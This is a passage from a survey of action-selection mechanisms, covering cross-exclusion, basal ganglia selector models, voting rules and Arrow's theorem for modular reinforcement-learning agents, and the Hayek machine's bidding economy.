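Minsky also wrote that the lock-out happens quickly, but its speed depends on how close the contest is and how strong the inhibition is. If both agents start from zero and *w* is 2, thirst stops receiving any drive after about 1.3 response times. This rises to about 3.5 if thirst has an urgency of 0.99 instead of 0.9, and to about 5.5 if *w* is 1.1 and the urgencies are unchanged. Two exactly equal agents both stay at a third of full activity when *w* is 2, but the balance is unstable. Any small disturbance grows by a factor of 2.7 in each response time,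 so random noise determines the winner. Minsky had left open how such a tie would be settled.

The same threshold applies to a group of any size, because one active agent's lead over another always follows the same equation. The group's total activity also stays low, even when no agent wins. Without inhibition, a hundred agents, each with an urgency of 1, would have a total activity of 100, but with a *w* of 0.5 the total is just under 2. This supports Minsky's idea that cross-exclusion protects a mind against avalanches.

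### The animal again

Once hunger has suppressed thirst, its activity equals its urgency, and thirst receives no drive as long as *u*₂ is less than *w* times *u*₁. With *w* at 2, thirst takes over only when it is more than twice as urgent as hunger. So the animal on the North Plain keeps eating until its hunger drops from 1.0 to 0.45, half its thirst of 0.9. If its hunger then stays at 0.45, it drinks at the lake until its thirst drops below 0.225. Ludlow's 1980 network uses this rule, which stops the dithering.

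The lock also gives the short-term memory that Minsky described. If something very salty briefly raises thirst to 2.5, thirst takes control and keeps it after its urgency returns to 0.9, because hunger at 1.0 is not twice as urgent. The weaker need stays in control only because of the earlier rise in thirst. This memory lasts only while the animal has some thirst, and if both urgencies drop to zero, so do both activities. To hold a choice without any input, the agents would have to excite themselves as well as inhibit their rivals.

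Persistence delays an animal's response to emergencies. Suppose an animal is eating with a hunger of 0.4 when a predator approaches, and the urgency of escape rises from zero by 0.1 every second. An animal that simply compared the two would run after four seconds. With *w* at 2, it runs after eight. If no urgency can exceed 1, an animal whose hunger stays above 0.5 never runs. Minsky had rejected holding the central marketplace less often because that would make the animal worse at dealing with emergencies, but cross-exclusion with equal weights has the same fault.

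A designer can reduce the problem by making the weights unequal. If hunger inhibits escape with a weight of 0.5, and escape inhibits hunger with a weight of 4, the animal now runs as soon as the threat exceeds half its hunger, which takes two seconds. It goes back to eating only when hunger is more than four times the threat. For two agents with unequal weights, the lock works as long as the product of the weights is greater than 1, and here it is 2.

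### Competition before and after Minsky

The mathematics is older than Minsky's book. In 1957 Keffer Hartline and Floyd Ratliff used nearly the same formula for the eye of the horseshoe crab, where cells reduce one another's responses. Stephen Grossberg, who models brains with differential equations, then worked out when such a competition leaves a single winner. His main results are in *Contour Enhancement, Short Term Memory, and Constancies in Reverberating Neural Networks* (1973).

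In Grossberg's network, each cell excites itself and inhibits all the others. The strength of both signals is a function *f* of the cell's activity, and the shape of *f* determines the outcome. Suppose two cells have activities of 3 and 2. If *f* is the square, they send signals of 9 and 4, so the ratio between them grows from 1.5 to 2.25, and the network ends with one winner. If the signal equals the activity, the ratio never changes. The network can then store any pattern, but it also amplifies faint noise as strongly as real input. If *f* levels off, as *x*/(1 + *x*) does, the signals are 0.75 and 0.67, and the differences between the cells eventually disappear.

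The most useful curve in Grossberg's account is S-shaped, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. It suppresses all activity below a *quenching threshold* and stores the rest after the input ends. Several agents can therefore stay active together while weaker ones drop out. Minsky's cross-exclusion lets only one agent stay active, which is better suited to controlling legs than to thinking.

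Grossberg (2013), in *Recurrent neural networks*, also reviews later work that shows a problem with unequal weights. With three agents, control can keep passing from one to the next even though nothing outside has changed. Suppose hunger inhibits thirst, thirst inhibits escape, and escape inhibits hunger, each with a weight of 2, while the links in the opposite direction have a weight of 0.5. All three urgencies stay at 1. When hunger is in control, it suppresses thirst but not escape, so escape grows and suppresses hunger. Escape inhibits thirst only weakly, so thirst grows and suppresses escape. Hunger then returns, and the cycle repeats.

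In 1983 Grossberg and Michael Cohen proved that a broad class of networks always settles if the two agents in every pair inhibit each other equally. A designer who wants an animal to run from predators promptly has to make some of the inhibition unequal. The guarantee then no longer applies, and the designer has to check that the weights contain no loop of inhibition that would keep the network from settling.

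In *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All* (2000), Wolfgang Maass, a computer scientist at Graz, compared the computing power of a competition with that of circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. If signals only run forward, a circuit needs at least *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + *n* of these gates to find the largest of *n* numbers, with a separate gate for each pair of inputs and one for each output. For 100 agents, that is 5,050 gates.

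Maass also proved that a single device that marks the *k* largest of several weighted sums can compute any yes-or-no function of yes-or-no inputs, given enough sums, even if all the weights are positive. Its structure is close to that of Selfridge's Pandemonium. The final contest can therefore do much of the computation as well as decide which agents control the body. Because the inhibition can stay fixed while learning changes only the positive weights, a society of agents could be born with its cross-exclusion in place and learn only what should excite each agent.

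### A selector in the middle

Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney, psychologists at the University of Sheffield, doubted that mutual inhibition settles conflicts between distant parts of the brain. In *The basal ganglia* (1999), they proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain, act as a central device that does this in all vertebrates. These structures receive signals from nearly the whole cortex and from regions below it.

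The proposed mechanism relies on inhibiting an inhibitor. The output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the regions that produce movement. Each system that could command the body, such as the one for feeding or the one for escape, sends its command toward the muscles and a copy to the basal ganglia. The overall strength of the copy gives the command's *salience*, which is how urgent it is in the present situation. The most salient copy leads cells in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, to inhibit the output cells that block that command, while its rivals stay blocked. These systems are therefore blocked by default, whereas Minsky's agents can act until a rival suppresses them.

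This looks much like the central marketplace that Minsky rejected. Redgrave and colleagues recognised the danger of dithering and proposed feedback to prevent it. When the brake comes off the winning command, its support rises and the losers' support drops. Suppose the selector doubles the urgency of whichever need is in control and then picks the largest. The hungry animal will again eat until its hunger has fallen to half its thirst. The animal in Minsky's story therefore dithers because the market gives the current winner no advantage, and it makes no difference whether the comparison happens in one place or many. Nobody could tell from the animal's walks between the plain and the lake which arrangement its brain contained.

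The selector also avoids most of Minsky's complaint that a total hides what went into it. Salience is a single number that loses the reasons behind it, but it only determines which command gets through. The command itself travels to the muscles by its own route, so comparing saliences cannot blend "left" and "right" into "straight ahead".

### Counting the wires

Redgrave and colleagues argue for a central selector mainly because it needs fewer connections. If each of *n* agents inhibits every other directly, the group needs *n*(*n* − 1) connections. A selector needs only two for each agent, one in and one out. With 100 agents, that is 9,900 connections against 200. Adding another agent then takes 200 new connections with direct inhibition and two with a selector. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should favour the design with fewer connections.

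The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the wiring inside the selector. A companion paper, *Layered control architectures in robots and vertebrates* (Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney, 1999), allows for this "overhead". It suggests that cells in the striatum compete by mutual inhibition over distances of about half a millimetre. If so, the 9,900 connections are still there but are much shorter, so the selector saves length of wire rather than number of connections. If the agents lie 50 millimetres apart on average, direct connections would need 495 metres of wire. A selector at the same distance would need about 15 metres, with 10 for the 200 long connections and about 5 for the short ones inside.

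The argument also wrongly assumes that rivals without a selector need a separate connection for every pair. Instead, every agent can excite one shared inhibitor, which sends all of them a signal of *w* times their total activity. Each agent also excites itself with a weight of *w*, which cancels its own share of the total. Each agent then receives exactly the inhibition in the equations above, with three connections per agent, or 300 for the whole group. Minsky called this shared inhibitor negative feedback. Its one limitation is that it cannot give each pair of agents its own weight.

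Engineers had already built something similar in silicon. Lazzaro, Ryckebusch and colleagues (1988), in *Winner-Take-All Networks of O(N) Complexity*, made chips whose wiring grows only in proportion to the number of competitors. Maass describes how all the competitors in such a circuit add their currents on a single wire. Later, Lynch, Musco and Parter (2019), in *Winner-Take-All Computation in Spiking Neural Networks*, studied how the size of a network trades off against the time it takes to find a winner when the neurons fire partly at random. The wiring argument is therefore good evidence against a brain full of pairwise connections, but much weaker evidence for a selector, since 300 connections are not many more than 200.

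Redgrave and colleagues also argued that if the choice emerges from the agents' own connections, a change to how an animal chews could alter when it stops eating. With a separate selector, evolution can improve one without disturbing the other. Hartley and Pipitone had complained of the same problem in subsumption layers.

### Rats with the brake stuck

Damage to the basal ganglia gives more direct evidence. When experimenters block their output to the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that directs the head and eyes, the colliculus stays uninhibited. The rat can still find and bite an object moving among its whiskers, so its coordination is intact. But it seems unable to ignore the object, and it doesn't get used to repeated touches. This suggests that one circuit makes the movement and a separate one permits it.

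Other lesions destroy the supply of dopamine to the striatum, which leaves the brake on. For about a day, the rats do not start moving in response to their surroundings, and they need tube feeding to survive. Later they walk, explore and eat again, but some walk into a corner and stay there for a long time, repeating the same steps and head movements. Prescott and colleagues compare them to a robot stuck in a corner, turning left and right in alternation.

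The recovery counts against a strong version of the theory, because the rats regain a good deal of their behaviour without a working selector. But Redgrave and colleagues thought that much selection happens outside the basal ganglia, with no identifiable device, and that the basal ganglia arbitrate between systems that lie far apart.

They also had to explain why recordings from the basal ganglia show activity related to perception, memory, emotion and much else. They answered that anything that affects a command's salience should show up there. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any signal in the region could be contributing to some command's salience. The disruption of switching in damaged animals is better evidence for the theory than the recordings.

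In *Agents of the mind* (2005), which cites Minsky's book, the neuroscientist James Houk treated areas of the cortex, together with their loops through the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, as a network of agents. These agents are far larger than Minsky's, and each has its own selector.

### The selector as a model

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001), in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia*, turned the proposal into equations. Their model has a selection pathway and a control pathway. In the selection pathway, each command inhibits its own output cells, while all the commands together excite every command's output cells. Because the output cells suppress actions, these signs are the reverse of those in Grossberg's network, where a cell excites itself and inhibits its rivals.

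In a toy version, the brake on each command is 0.5, plus half the total salience of all commands, minus twice the command's own salience, and never below zero. If the saliences are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the total is 1.3 and the brakes are 0, 0.35 and 0.95, so only the first command gets through. The command with a salience of 0.4 would have a brake of zero if it were alone, so it loses only because the stronger command raises the brake on all of them.

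This toy version needs no mutual inhibition, so the 9,900 hidden connections disappear. But if two commands each have a salience of 0.8, both get through, which matters if one is "turn left" and the other "turn right". The model also fails if twenty more commands, each with a salience of only 0.1, join the original three. The total salience rises to 3.3 and the brake on the strongest command to 0.55, so no command gets through. To prevent this, the shared excitation has to shrink as the number of commands grows. In the full model, the control pathway regulates the selection pathway so that it keeps working.

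ModelDB, a public archive of brain models, holds code for the 2001 model, so anyone can run it, whereas Minsky never published cross-exclusion as code.

In 2007 Gurney and the neuroscientist Rafal Bogacz gave a model of this kind a provable property, in *The basal ganglia and cortex implement optimal decision making between alternative actions*. Suppose a brain is collecting evidence about which of several actions is the right one, and *y*ᵢ is the evidence so far for action *i*. If all the actions were equally likely at the start, the probability that *i* is right is e^*y*ᵢ divided by the sum of e^*y* over all the actions. Take the logarithm and change the sign, and the result is

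brake on *i* = ln(sum of all e^*y*) − *y*ᵢ

This has the same form as the toy version, in that every action raises a common term and each action subtracts a term for itself. The brake is close to zero when the brain is nearly certain of *i*. Suppose the evidence for three actions is 3, 1 and 0. The first has a brake of 0.17, which means a probability of 84 per cent. If the rule is to act at 95 per cent, the brake must fall below 0.05, so the animal waits. When the evidence reaches 5, 1.5 and 0, the brake is 0.04 and the animal acts.

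Statisticians know this procedure as a sequential probability ratio test. For two options, no other test with the same error rates needs less evidence on average. For more than two, the version that Bogacz and Gurney used needs close to the minimum when errors are rare. The match with the brain depends on cells in one part of the basal ganglia responding roughly exponentially to their input, as they did in recordings that Bogacz and Gurney cited.

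This is the strongest mathematical result about a selector of this kind, but it covers only part of Minsky's problem. The test is optimal when one action is correct and the animal has to find out which, as when it judges which way a shape is moving. An animal choosing between eating and drinking has no correct answer to discover, since it needs both. The proof also doesn't cover what happens after the choice, when the animal has to persist or give up.

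### The selector in a robot

Those questions arise when a model has to control a body. Prescott, Gurney and colleagues (2002), in *The Robot Basal Ganglia*, connected the model to a small wheeled robot with a gripper, which had to behave somewhat like a hungry rat in a strange place. The robot could look for a wall, follow a wall, look for a cylinder that stood for food, pick the cylinder up and put it down. Simulated fear and hunger helped set the salience of each action, and the model selected which one controlled the motors.

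The robot shows that the equations can produce sensible sequences of actions outside a simulation, but not that a rat's brain works the same way, because a designer chose the five actions and the formulas for their salience. As with Humphrys's rewards, those formulas may account for much of the robot's sensible behaviour.

Testing how a model fails is more informative, because a model that copies a brain should also fail like one. In 2024 Prescott, Montes Gonzalez and colleagues varied the robot's simulated dopamine in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*. With less dopamine, the robot slowed down, and at very low levels it could not start moving. Stronger input partly restored its movement, much as a striking stimulus can get an animal without dopamine to move. With too much dopamine, traces of the losing actions mixed with the winning one, and the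 robot sometimes switched actions more often. At both extremes it could get trapped in pointless behaviour. These effects resemble those seen in animals and patients with disturbed dopamine, but only qualitatively.

### Layers in the vertebrate brain

Prescott and colleagues argued in their 1999 comparison that vertebrate brains have both a selector and layers of the sort Brooks built. Their example is the rat's defences against harm. At the bottom, the spinal cord pulls a paw away from something hot. Above it, the hindbrain makes the rat startle at a sudden noise. The midbrain selects a response according to the threat's distance. A wild rat freezes when a threat is more than ten metres away, flees when it is between five and ten metres away and there is a way out, and screams and then attacks when it is less than half a metre away. Higher still, the amygdala learns to treat a harmless signal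 as a warning.

Each layer works without those above it. A rat or cat that has lost its whole cortex still looks for food, eats enough to keep its weight, and fights or escapes when attacked, although clumsily. Brooks's robots likewise fall back on their lower layers when a higher one fails.

The parallel has limits, some of which Prescott and colleagues point out. Brooks never altered a finished layer, whereas evolution has reorganised old parts of the brain many times. The main divisions of the vertebrate brain are also at least 400 million years old and present in every class of vertebrates, so it is hard to show that evolution added them one by one. Brooks had said that his architecture was not a model of biology. The rat's defences are a favourable case for the parallel, because safety normally outranks everything else and a fixed order of priority does little harm. Feeding, drinking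 and mating have no fixed order, which is why Prescott and colleagues thought that vertebrates needed a selector as well.

The comparison includes an experiment directly relevant to suppression, reported by Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist who studies fear. Rats learned to fear a tone that came with an electric shock. When the experimenters turned the shock off, the fear faded over several weeks until the rats no longer reacted to the tone. The experimenters then damaged part of the frontal cortex, and the fear returned at full strength on the first trial. Apparently the amygdala had kept the learned fear throughout, and the frontal cortex had learned to inhibit it.

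Runaway in Brooks's robot is in the same position whenever a higher layer blocks it. The tone experiment also resembles Minsky's account of suppressors, since a learned agent was holding back a reaction that the rest of the brain was still ready to produce. Minsky had worried that nobody can observe a thought that never occurs. The experiment avoided this problem by removing the inhibition and observing the reaction that followed.

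## Arbitration as voting, 2003 to 2015

A selector that compares saliences, like the one in the basal ganglia model, works only if the brain already measures hunger and fear on one scale. Voting requires only that each agent rank the possible actions by how well they serve its own job. A rule then combines the rankings into one choice. People had studied such rules for human elections since the eighteenth century, and their results, some of them discouraging, also apply when a mind's agents are treated as voters.

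### A circle of majorities

Suppose an animal can go to the plain, the lake or its den, and three agents vote on where to go.

| Agent | First choice | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | plain | lake (a few plants grow there) | den |
| Thirst | lake | den (water drips from the roof) | plain |
| Fear | den | plain | lake (predators drink there) |

Hunger and Fear rank the plain above the lake, so the plain beats the lake by two votes to one. Hunger and Thirst rank the lake above the den, so the lake beats the den. But Thirst and Fear rank the den above the plain, so the den beats the plain, and every action loses to another.

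If the animal kept comparing its present course with one alternative, it could go from the plain to the den, from the den to the lake, and from the lake back to the plain. Minsky's animal dithered because each bite and sip changed its needs, but this one can dither even when its needs stay the same. Holding only two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining action, ends the cycle. But the action left out of the first vote then always wins, so whatever sets the order of the votes determines what the animal does.

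Giving the agents different strengths doesn't help much. With strengths of 5, 4 and 3, any two agents still outweigh the third and the circle remains. It disappears only when one agent has at least half of the total strength, and an agent with more than half always wins.

Three agents can order three actions in 216 ways, and 12 of these (about 6 per cent) form a circle. Circles become more common as the number of actions grows, and if agents order a large number of actions at random, there is almost never one that beats all the others.

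### Anigrafs

Whitman Richards, a cognitive scientist at MIT, pictured a mind as a society of simple "mental organisms", or daemons, in a draft of *Anigrafs* (Richards 2007), which MIT Press published in 2015. Each daemon favours one action and has a voting strength that rises and falls with its desire. Richards thought that the agents in one mind would not order their actions at random. He used rankings because he saw no obvious way to compare a craving for food with a craving for sex.

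An *anigraf* is the graph of such a society. Each point is an agent and the action it favours, and a line joins two similar actions. All the agents share the graph, and each ranks the actions by how few steps they are from its favourite. An agent that cannot get its first choice therefore supports a neighbouring action.

Richards's first example is a puppet that sees something attractive ahead and suspects a predator has left it as a lure. Five agents have these strengths: Flee 10, Inspect 8, Attack 7, Hide 4 and Freeze 0. Fleeing, hiding and freezing all resemble one another, freezing also resembles inspecting, and inspecting resembles attacking. He then applies several rules to these strengths.

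| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| The strongest agent decides | Flee, with 10 |
| Add the agents up as forces and take the nearest action | Attack |
| Each action gets its own agent's strength plus its neighbours' | Freeze, with 22 |
| The same, but the neighbours count half | Flee, with 12, against 11.5 for Inspect |
| Pairwise tally | Inspect |

The *pairwise tally*, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proposed in 1785 and Richards adopted, holds a separate vote between every pair of actions. Between fleeing and inspecting, the Flee and Hide agents vote for fleeing with a combined strength of 14, Inspect and Attack vote for inspecting with 15, and Freeze is equally close to both. Inspecting also beats hiding and freezing, each by 15 to 14, and attacking by 22 to 7. Richards preferred this rule because it doesn't require deciding how much a second choice should count. He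 also argued that its winner is the choice most likely to be correct. That argument treats votes as noisy judgements about a right answer, so it applies better to judging whether the object is a lure than to choosing between food and water.

The tally still compares agents, though, because a strength of 10 for Flee and 8 for Inspect puts the two desires on one scale. A small change in one agent's strength can also alter the result. If Hide's strength rose from 4 to 6, freezing would beat every other action, although the agent for freezing has no strength.

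### Why related preferences seldom form a circle

The shared graph helps because resemblance is symmetric, so the plain is as much like the lake as the lake is like the plain. In the circle of plain, lake and den, Hunger's ranking would mean that the plain is more like the lake than like the den. Thirst's would mean that the lake is more like the den than like the plain, and Fear's that the den is more like the plain than like the lake. Together, these rankings would make the likeness of plain and lake greater than itself, which is impossible. So with three actions, agents that share one graph cannot produce the circle.

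Some larger graphs are also safe. If the actions lie along a line, the middle one always wins, where "middle" means that neither side of it has more than half of the total strength. Any action to its left loses because the middle agent and every agent to its right are closer to the middle action than to the one on the left. The same argument applies to actions on its right.

Pairwise votes can go in a circle when the options form a ring, as the headings open to a moving animal do. Suppose five evenly spaced headings, numbered in order round a circle, have agents with strengths of 3, 3, 6, 1 and 7. Each agent votes for whichever of two headings is nearer its own, and abstains if they are equally near. Heading 1 then beats heading 2 by 10 to 9, heading 2 beats heading 5 by 9 to 8, and heading 5 beats heading 1 by 8 to 6. Headings 3 and 4 each lose to one of these, so no heading beats all the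 others.

Richards measured how often a vote has no winner by simulating graphs in which each pair of actions had an even chance of being linked and the agents had random strengths. When all the agents shared the graph, about 4 per cent of votes had no winner. When each agent picked its own neighbours at random, so that one might link hiding to fleeing without the other linking back, the figure rose to as much as 20 per cent. A single agent with a graph entirely its own raised the rate about as much as every agent getting one link wrong.

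Haphazard votes are more likely to prevent a winner in sparse graphs. Richards let agents vote haphazardly between actions they ranked third or lower. He found that when few votes are haphazard, the chance of having no winner rises (1 − *p*)/*p* times as fast as their share, where *p* is the proportion of pairs with a link. If half the pairs have a link, 1 per cent of haphazard votes leads to no winner about 1 per cent of the time. If a tenth do, it's about 9 per cent. A chain of actions guarantees a winner only if every agent also correctly orders the actions it has little stake in.

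The tally also takes many separate votes, 4,950 for 100 actions. Richards designed a neural network that first makes a shortlist, using the rule that counts neighbours at half strength, and then holds votes only within it. A shortlist of nine needs 36 votes. In simulations with shortlists longer than eight, more than 98 per cent of the winners matched those of the full tally. The loser of each vote shuts down, so if the votes form a circle, every candidate shuts down and the network produces no winner. Richards counted this as an advantage because the other rules always produce a winner, even when the agents disagree.

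He also found a use for circles. In one design, two creatures dance by moving together to kiss, stopping, moving apart and stopping again. Each has extra agents that vote on its partner's behalf. If the four movements beat one another in a circle, the vote never settles and the creatures keep dancing. About 5 per cent of random strengths produced such a circle, often enough for a creature to find one by trial and error.

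The simulations show how often a society of this kind reaches a decision by voting, but not whether an animal in Tyrrell's world that decided this way would outlive one that used a simpler rule.

### Arrow's theorem inside one creature

Richards avoided most circles by assuming that the agents share a picture of the world. In 2006 Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas asked what happens without that assumption. They were interested in programs that a person writes in part and reinforcement learning completes, and they wanted to combine learning agents whose goals might conflict. Each agent gives its Q-values to an arbitrator, which picks the action. Q-values are the learned estimates of future reward that Humphrys's agents used for their bids.

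Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list five conditions that an ideal arbitrator should meet:

- *Universality*: it works for any set of agents.
- *Unanimity*: if every agent prefers an action, the arbitrator picks that action.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the arbitrator's order of two actions depends only on how the agents value those two, whatever they think of a third.
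- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all of one agent's values by the same positive number makes no difference.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no agent gets its way all the time.

Simpkins and Isbell state the third condition as a property of each agent's own preferences, but the proof needs the version above, which is about the arbitrator's order.

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas showed that with three or more actions no arbitrator can meet all five. The result follows from the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections. Arrow's voters only rank their options, while Q-values are numbers, so the first step is to reduce the numbers to rankings. Suppose an agent values one action at 5 and another at 4.8. Multiplying its values by 500 and then subtracting 2,400 turns them into 100 and 0, but the agent would behave the same if it were alone. If the arbitrator has to ignore every change of this kind, both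 multiplying and adding a constant, it can use only the order of the two actions.

The rest of the proof uses the circle of plain, lake and den. Suppose that Hunger and Thirst always prevail when they agree. Both rank the lake above the den, so the arbitrator does too. If it ranks the plain above the lake, or level with it, then it also ranks the plain above the den, as only Hunger does. If it ranks the plain below the lake, it agrees with Thirst against the other two. Either way, one agent has overruled two on some pair of actions. By independence, it will do so whenever the votes on that pair fall the same way, and a further step extends its power to every pair, which makes it a dictator. The result holds without the starting assumption, because unanimity lets all three agents prevail together, and the same reasoning shows that some smaller group can as well.

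### What the theorem leaves open

Simpkins and Isbell put this result under the heading "Ideal Action Selection is Impossible". The heading is true if "ideal" means meeting the five conditions, but it could be misread as saying that agents with separate goals cannot share a body sensibly, which nobody has proved. The extended Rosenblatt and Payton hierarchy fails scale invariance, yet it did best in Tyrrell's comparison.

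The theorem also assumes that the arbitrator ranks all the actions, or at least chooses consistently when some of them become unavailable. An arbitrator that chose the den whenever the votes formed a cycle would always reach a decision. It might choose inconsistently when a fallen tree blocked the way to the den, but an animal could tolerate that.

The theorem mainly concerns agents whose rewards nobody can compare. When one designer builds all the agents, or they evolve together, their strengths can be on a common scale. Minsky's cross-exclusion depends on this, since one agent's activity directly reduces another's. The theorem applies when the agents have different authors, as in Humphrys's World-Wide-Mind, and when several people rate a language model's answers but the training method needs a single reward.

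### Adding up the agents' values

The most common way round the theorem is to give up scale invariance, require every agent to put its values on the same scale, and add them. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this with Q-values, letting each agent learn from its own rewards. They showed that the creature as a whole behaves optimally if the agents learn by a method called Sarsa, but not if they use ordinary Q-learning.

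The difference is in what each agent assumes about the future. Suppose an animal stands at a fork with food on the left and water on the right, and taking one makes the other vanish. Each is worth 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Under Q-learning, Hunger values going left at 1 and waiting at 0.9, because the method assumes that Hunger will control the next step and go left. Thirst likewise values going right at 1 and waiting at 0.9. The totals are 1 for left, 1 for right and 1.8 for waiting, so the animal waits. The totals are the same at the next step, so it waits again.

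Sarsa instead uses the value of the action the body actually takes next. If the agents learn at full speed, each update while the animal waits multiplies the value of waiting by 0.9. After six updates that value is below 0.5 for each agent, so the total is below 1 and the animal goes one way or the other. This answers much of Humphrys's complaint that totals cause dithering.

Adding modules' values requires their rewards to be on a common scale. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, considers a programmer who replaces a rabbit's wolf-avoiding module with another programmer's, whose rewards are several times larger. The new module's values then determine nearly every choice, and the rabbit hardly looks for food. Simpkins and Isbell tested this on a grid of 25 squares, where one module gained 1 point for finding food and the other lost 1 point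 for meeting the wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, the rabbit that added its modules' values settled at a lower score than before.

Multiplying the values is an alternative that works without a common scale, provided that the agents share a zero point and all the values are positive. Suppose agent 1 values *a* at 5 and *b* at 4.8, while agent 2 values them at 1 and 3. The products are 5 for *a* and 14.4 for *b*, so the body does *b*, and it still does *b* if agent 1's values are 100 times larger. But adding 100 to both of agent 2's values, which would not change how agent 2 behaves alone, makes the products 505 and 494.4, so the body does *a*.

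Even a common scale isn't enough if agents discount the future at different rates. Suppose Play earns 2 for each day of play, and each day of delay halves the value of its rewards. Work earns 1 for each day of work, and each day of delay multiplies the value of its rewards by 0.9. Playing every day has a total value of 4, and working every day has a total value of 10. The best plan is to play today and work every day after that, for a total of 2 + 9 = 11. But the totals are the same tomorrow, so the creature plays again, and it ends up playing every day, the worst of the three plans. To keep to the best plan, it would have to remember that it had already played. No reward that depends only on the present situation and action can produce that behaviour, so a designer has to give all the agents one discount rate or include past choices in the situation.

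### A reward for the whole creature

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas suggested giving up the non-dictatorship condition and having a "benevolent dictator" pick the action for the good of the whole. They proposed treating arbitration as scheduling, with the programmer writing down the trade-offs between the agents. This avoids comparing the agents' values, but the programmer has to know the right trade-offs and may get them wrong. Tyrrell's hand-set weights, for example, worked badly when food became scarce.

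In Simpkins and Isbell's method, the dictator is an arbitrator that learns from its own reward which module should choose the action in each situation. It doesn't use the modules' values, so multiplying the wolf module's rewards by 10 did not harm it. The method is close to Lin's learned switch. Simpkins and Isbell write that the other four conditions still hold "by Arrow's theorem", but this is a mistake, because the theorem shows only that the five cannot all hold together. Unanimity does hold, because if every module proposes the same action, it doesn't matter which one the arbitrator picks. Scale invariance also holds, because rescaling a module's rewards doesn't change what it proposes.

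The test favoured their arbitrator, because its reward was the same points system that they used for scoring. The rabbit that added values never learned from those points. The saving in storage was also modest. The arbitrator has to tell apart all 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf, and for each one it stores two values, one per module, while a single learner would store four, one per move. The main drawback is that the designer has to write one reward for the whole creature, which is the kind of single measure of success that Selfridge complained about.

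Later work kept the learned arbitrator and varied what it controls. Gupta, Anand and colleagues, in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, address the same problem of separately written modules with misaligned rewards. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds modules made of rules or logic, and compares an arbitrator that picks one module at a time with one that weights them all. A rule such as "never enter the water" has no reward scale in common with other modules, so it cannot be combined with them by adding up values.

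### Giving up one of the other conditions

In anigrafs, Richards gives up universality by allowing only agents whose preferences fit the shared graph. A new agent whose similarity judgments conflict with the graph must change them or be excluded.

An arbitrator can give up independence by rescaling each agent's values from 0 for its worst action to 1 for its best, then adding them. Suppose agent 1 values three actions at 10, 6 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 4, 5 and 0. The rescaled totals are 1.8, 1.6 and 0, so the first action wins. If agent 2's value for the third action rises from 0 to 3, the totals become 1.5, 1.6 and 0, and the second action wins. Neither agent changed its values for the first two actions, and both still ranked the third last. In the same way, a change in how much an animal values a distant puddle could switch its choice between the plain and the den.

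Fixed priority often works well even though it violates the last condition, non-dictatorship, which seems the worst one to give up. If the top agent decides whenever it has a preference, and the next one decides only when the top agent is indifferent, the other four conditions still hold. Whether this is harmful depends on how often the agents near the top have a preference. Humphrys's cliff-avoiding agent could outrank every other agent and still leave them in control nearly all the time. Bryson's ordered list, with fleeing from predators at the top, comes close to this. Hunger and thirst are harder to rank because both matter for most of the day.

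## Control won by bidding, 1996 to 2022

Hunger and thirst need a ranking that changes during the day, and an auction can supply one. In *Cross-Exclusion*, Minsky described a marketplace of urgencies in which "the highest bidder takes control", but rejected it because a hungry and thirsty animal would walk back and forth between food and water. His bidders paid nothing, so an agent that won control of the body and wasted it was no worse off. Later designers charged agents for control or assigned it by lottery, but only some of their designs avoid the problem he described.

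### The Hayek machine

In John Holland's *bucket brigade*, a 1985 learning scheme, agents bid for the right to act, and each winner pays its bid to the winner of the previous step. In the mid-1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum developed this idea into the *Hayek machine*, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. As Baum explained in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, the price of an agent's turn comes to estimate the future reward from using that agent, and the market gives the next turn to the agent with the highest estimate.

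Suppose a program earns 10 for moving a buried block onto a tower. An agent called Clear owns the right to act. It removes the blocks on top and sells the right to another agent, Grasp, for 5. Grasp picks up the buried block and sells the right to a third agent, Stack, for 7. Stack puts the block on the tower and collects the 10. Grasp makes a profit of 2 and Stack makes 3, because each leaves the blocks in a more valuable arrangement than it found them in.

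An agent called Fidget, which only waves the hand, can outbid Grasp by offering 6. The block is no nearer the tower afterwards, so Grasp still offers 5 and Fidget loses 1. If Fidget started with 20, it has nothing left after twenty turns, and the machine removes it. A new agent that lifts and places the block in one movement can also offer 6, but it collects the 10 and keeps 4. A new agent can therefore establish itself only by doing better than the agents it displaces.

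Baum and Igor Durdanovic based a later version, published in 2000 as *Evolution of Cooperative Problem-Solving in an Artificial Economy*, on two rules. Under *property rights*, only the agent that has bought the right to act can change the world, and it keeps that right until another agent buys it. Under *conservation of money*, whatever one agent pays, another receives, and new money enters only as a reward from outside. The essay *Compuchemical Economies* treats the paper as a search for the least that a productive market needs.

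The blocks example shows what goes wrong without these rules. If every agent could act at once and they all shared the reward, Fidget would collect 2.5 each time for waving the hand. If each seller received 1 more than the buyer paid, two agents could sell the blocks back and forth at a constant price, each gaining 1 per round trip without moving anything.

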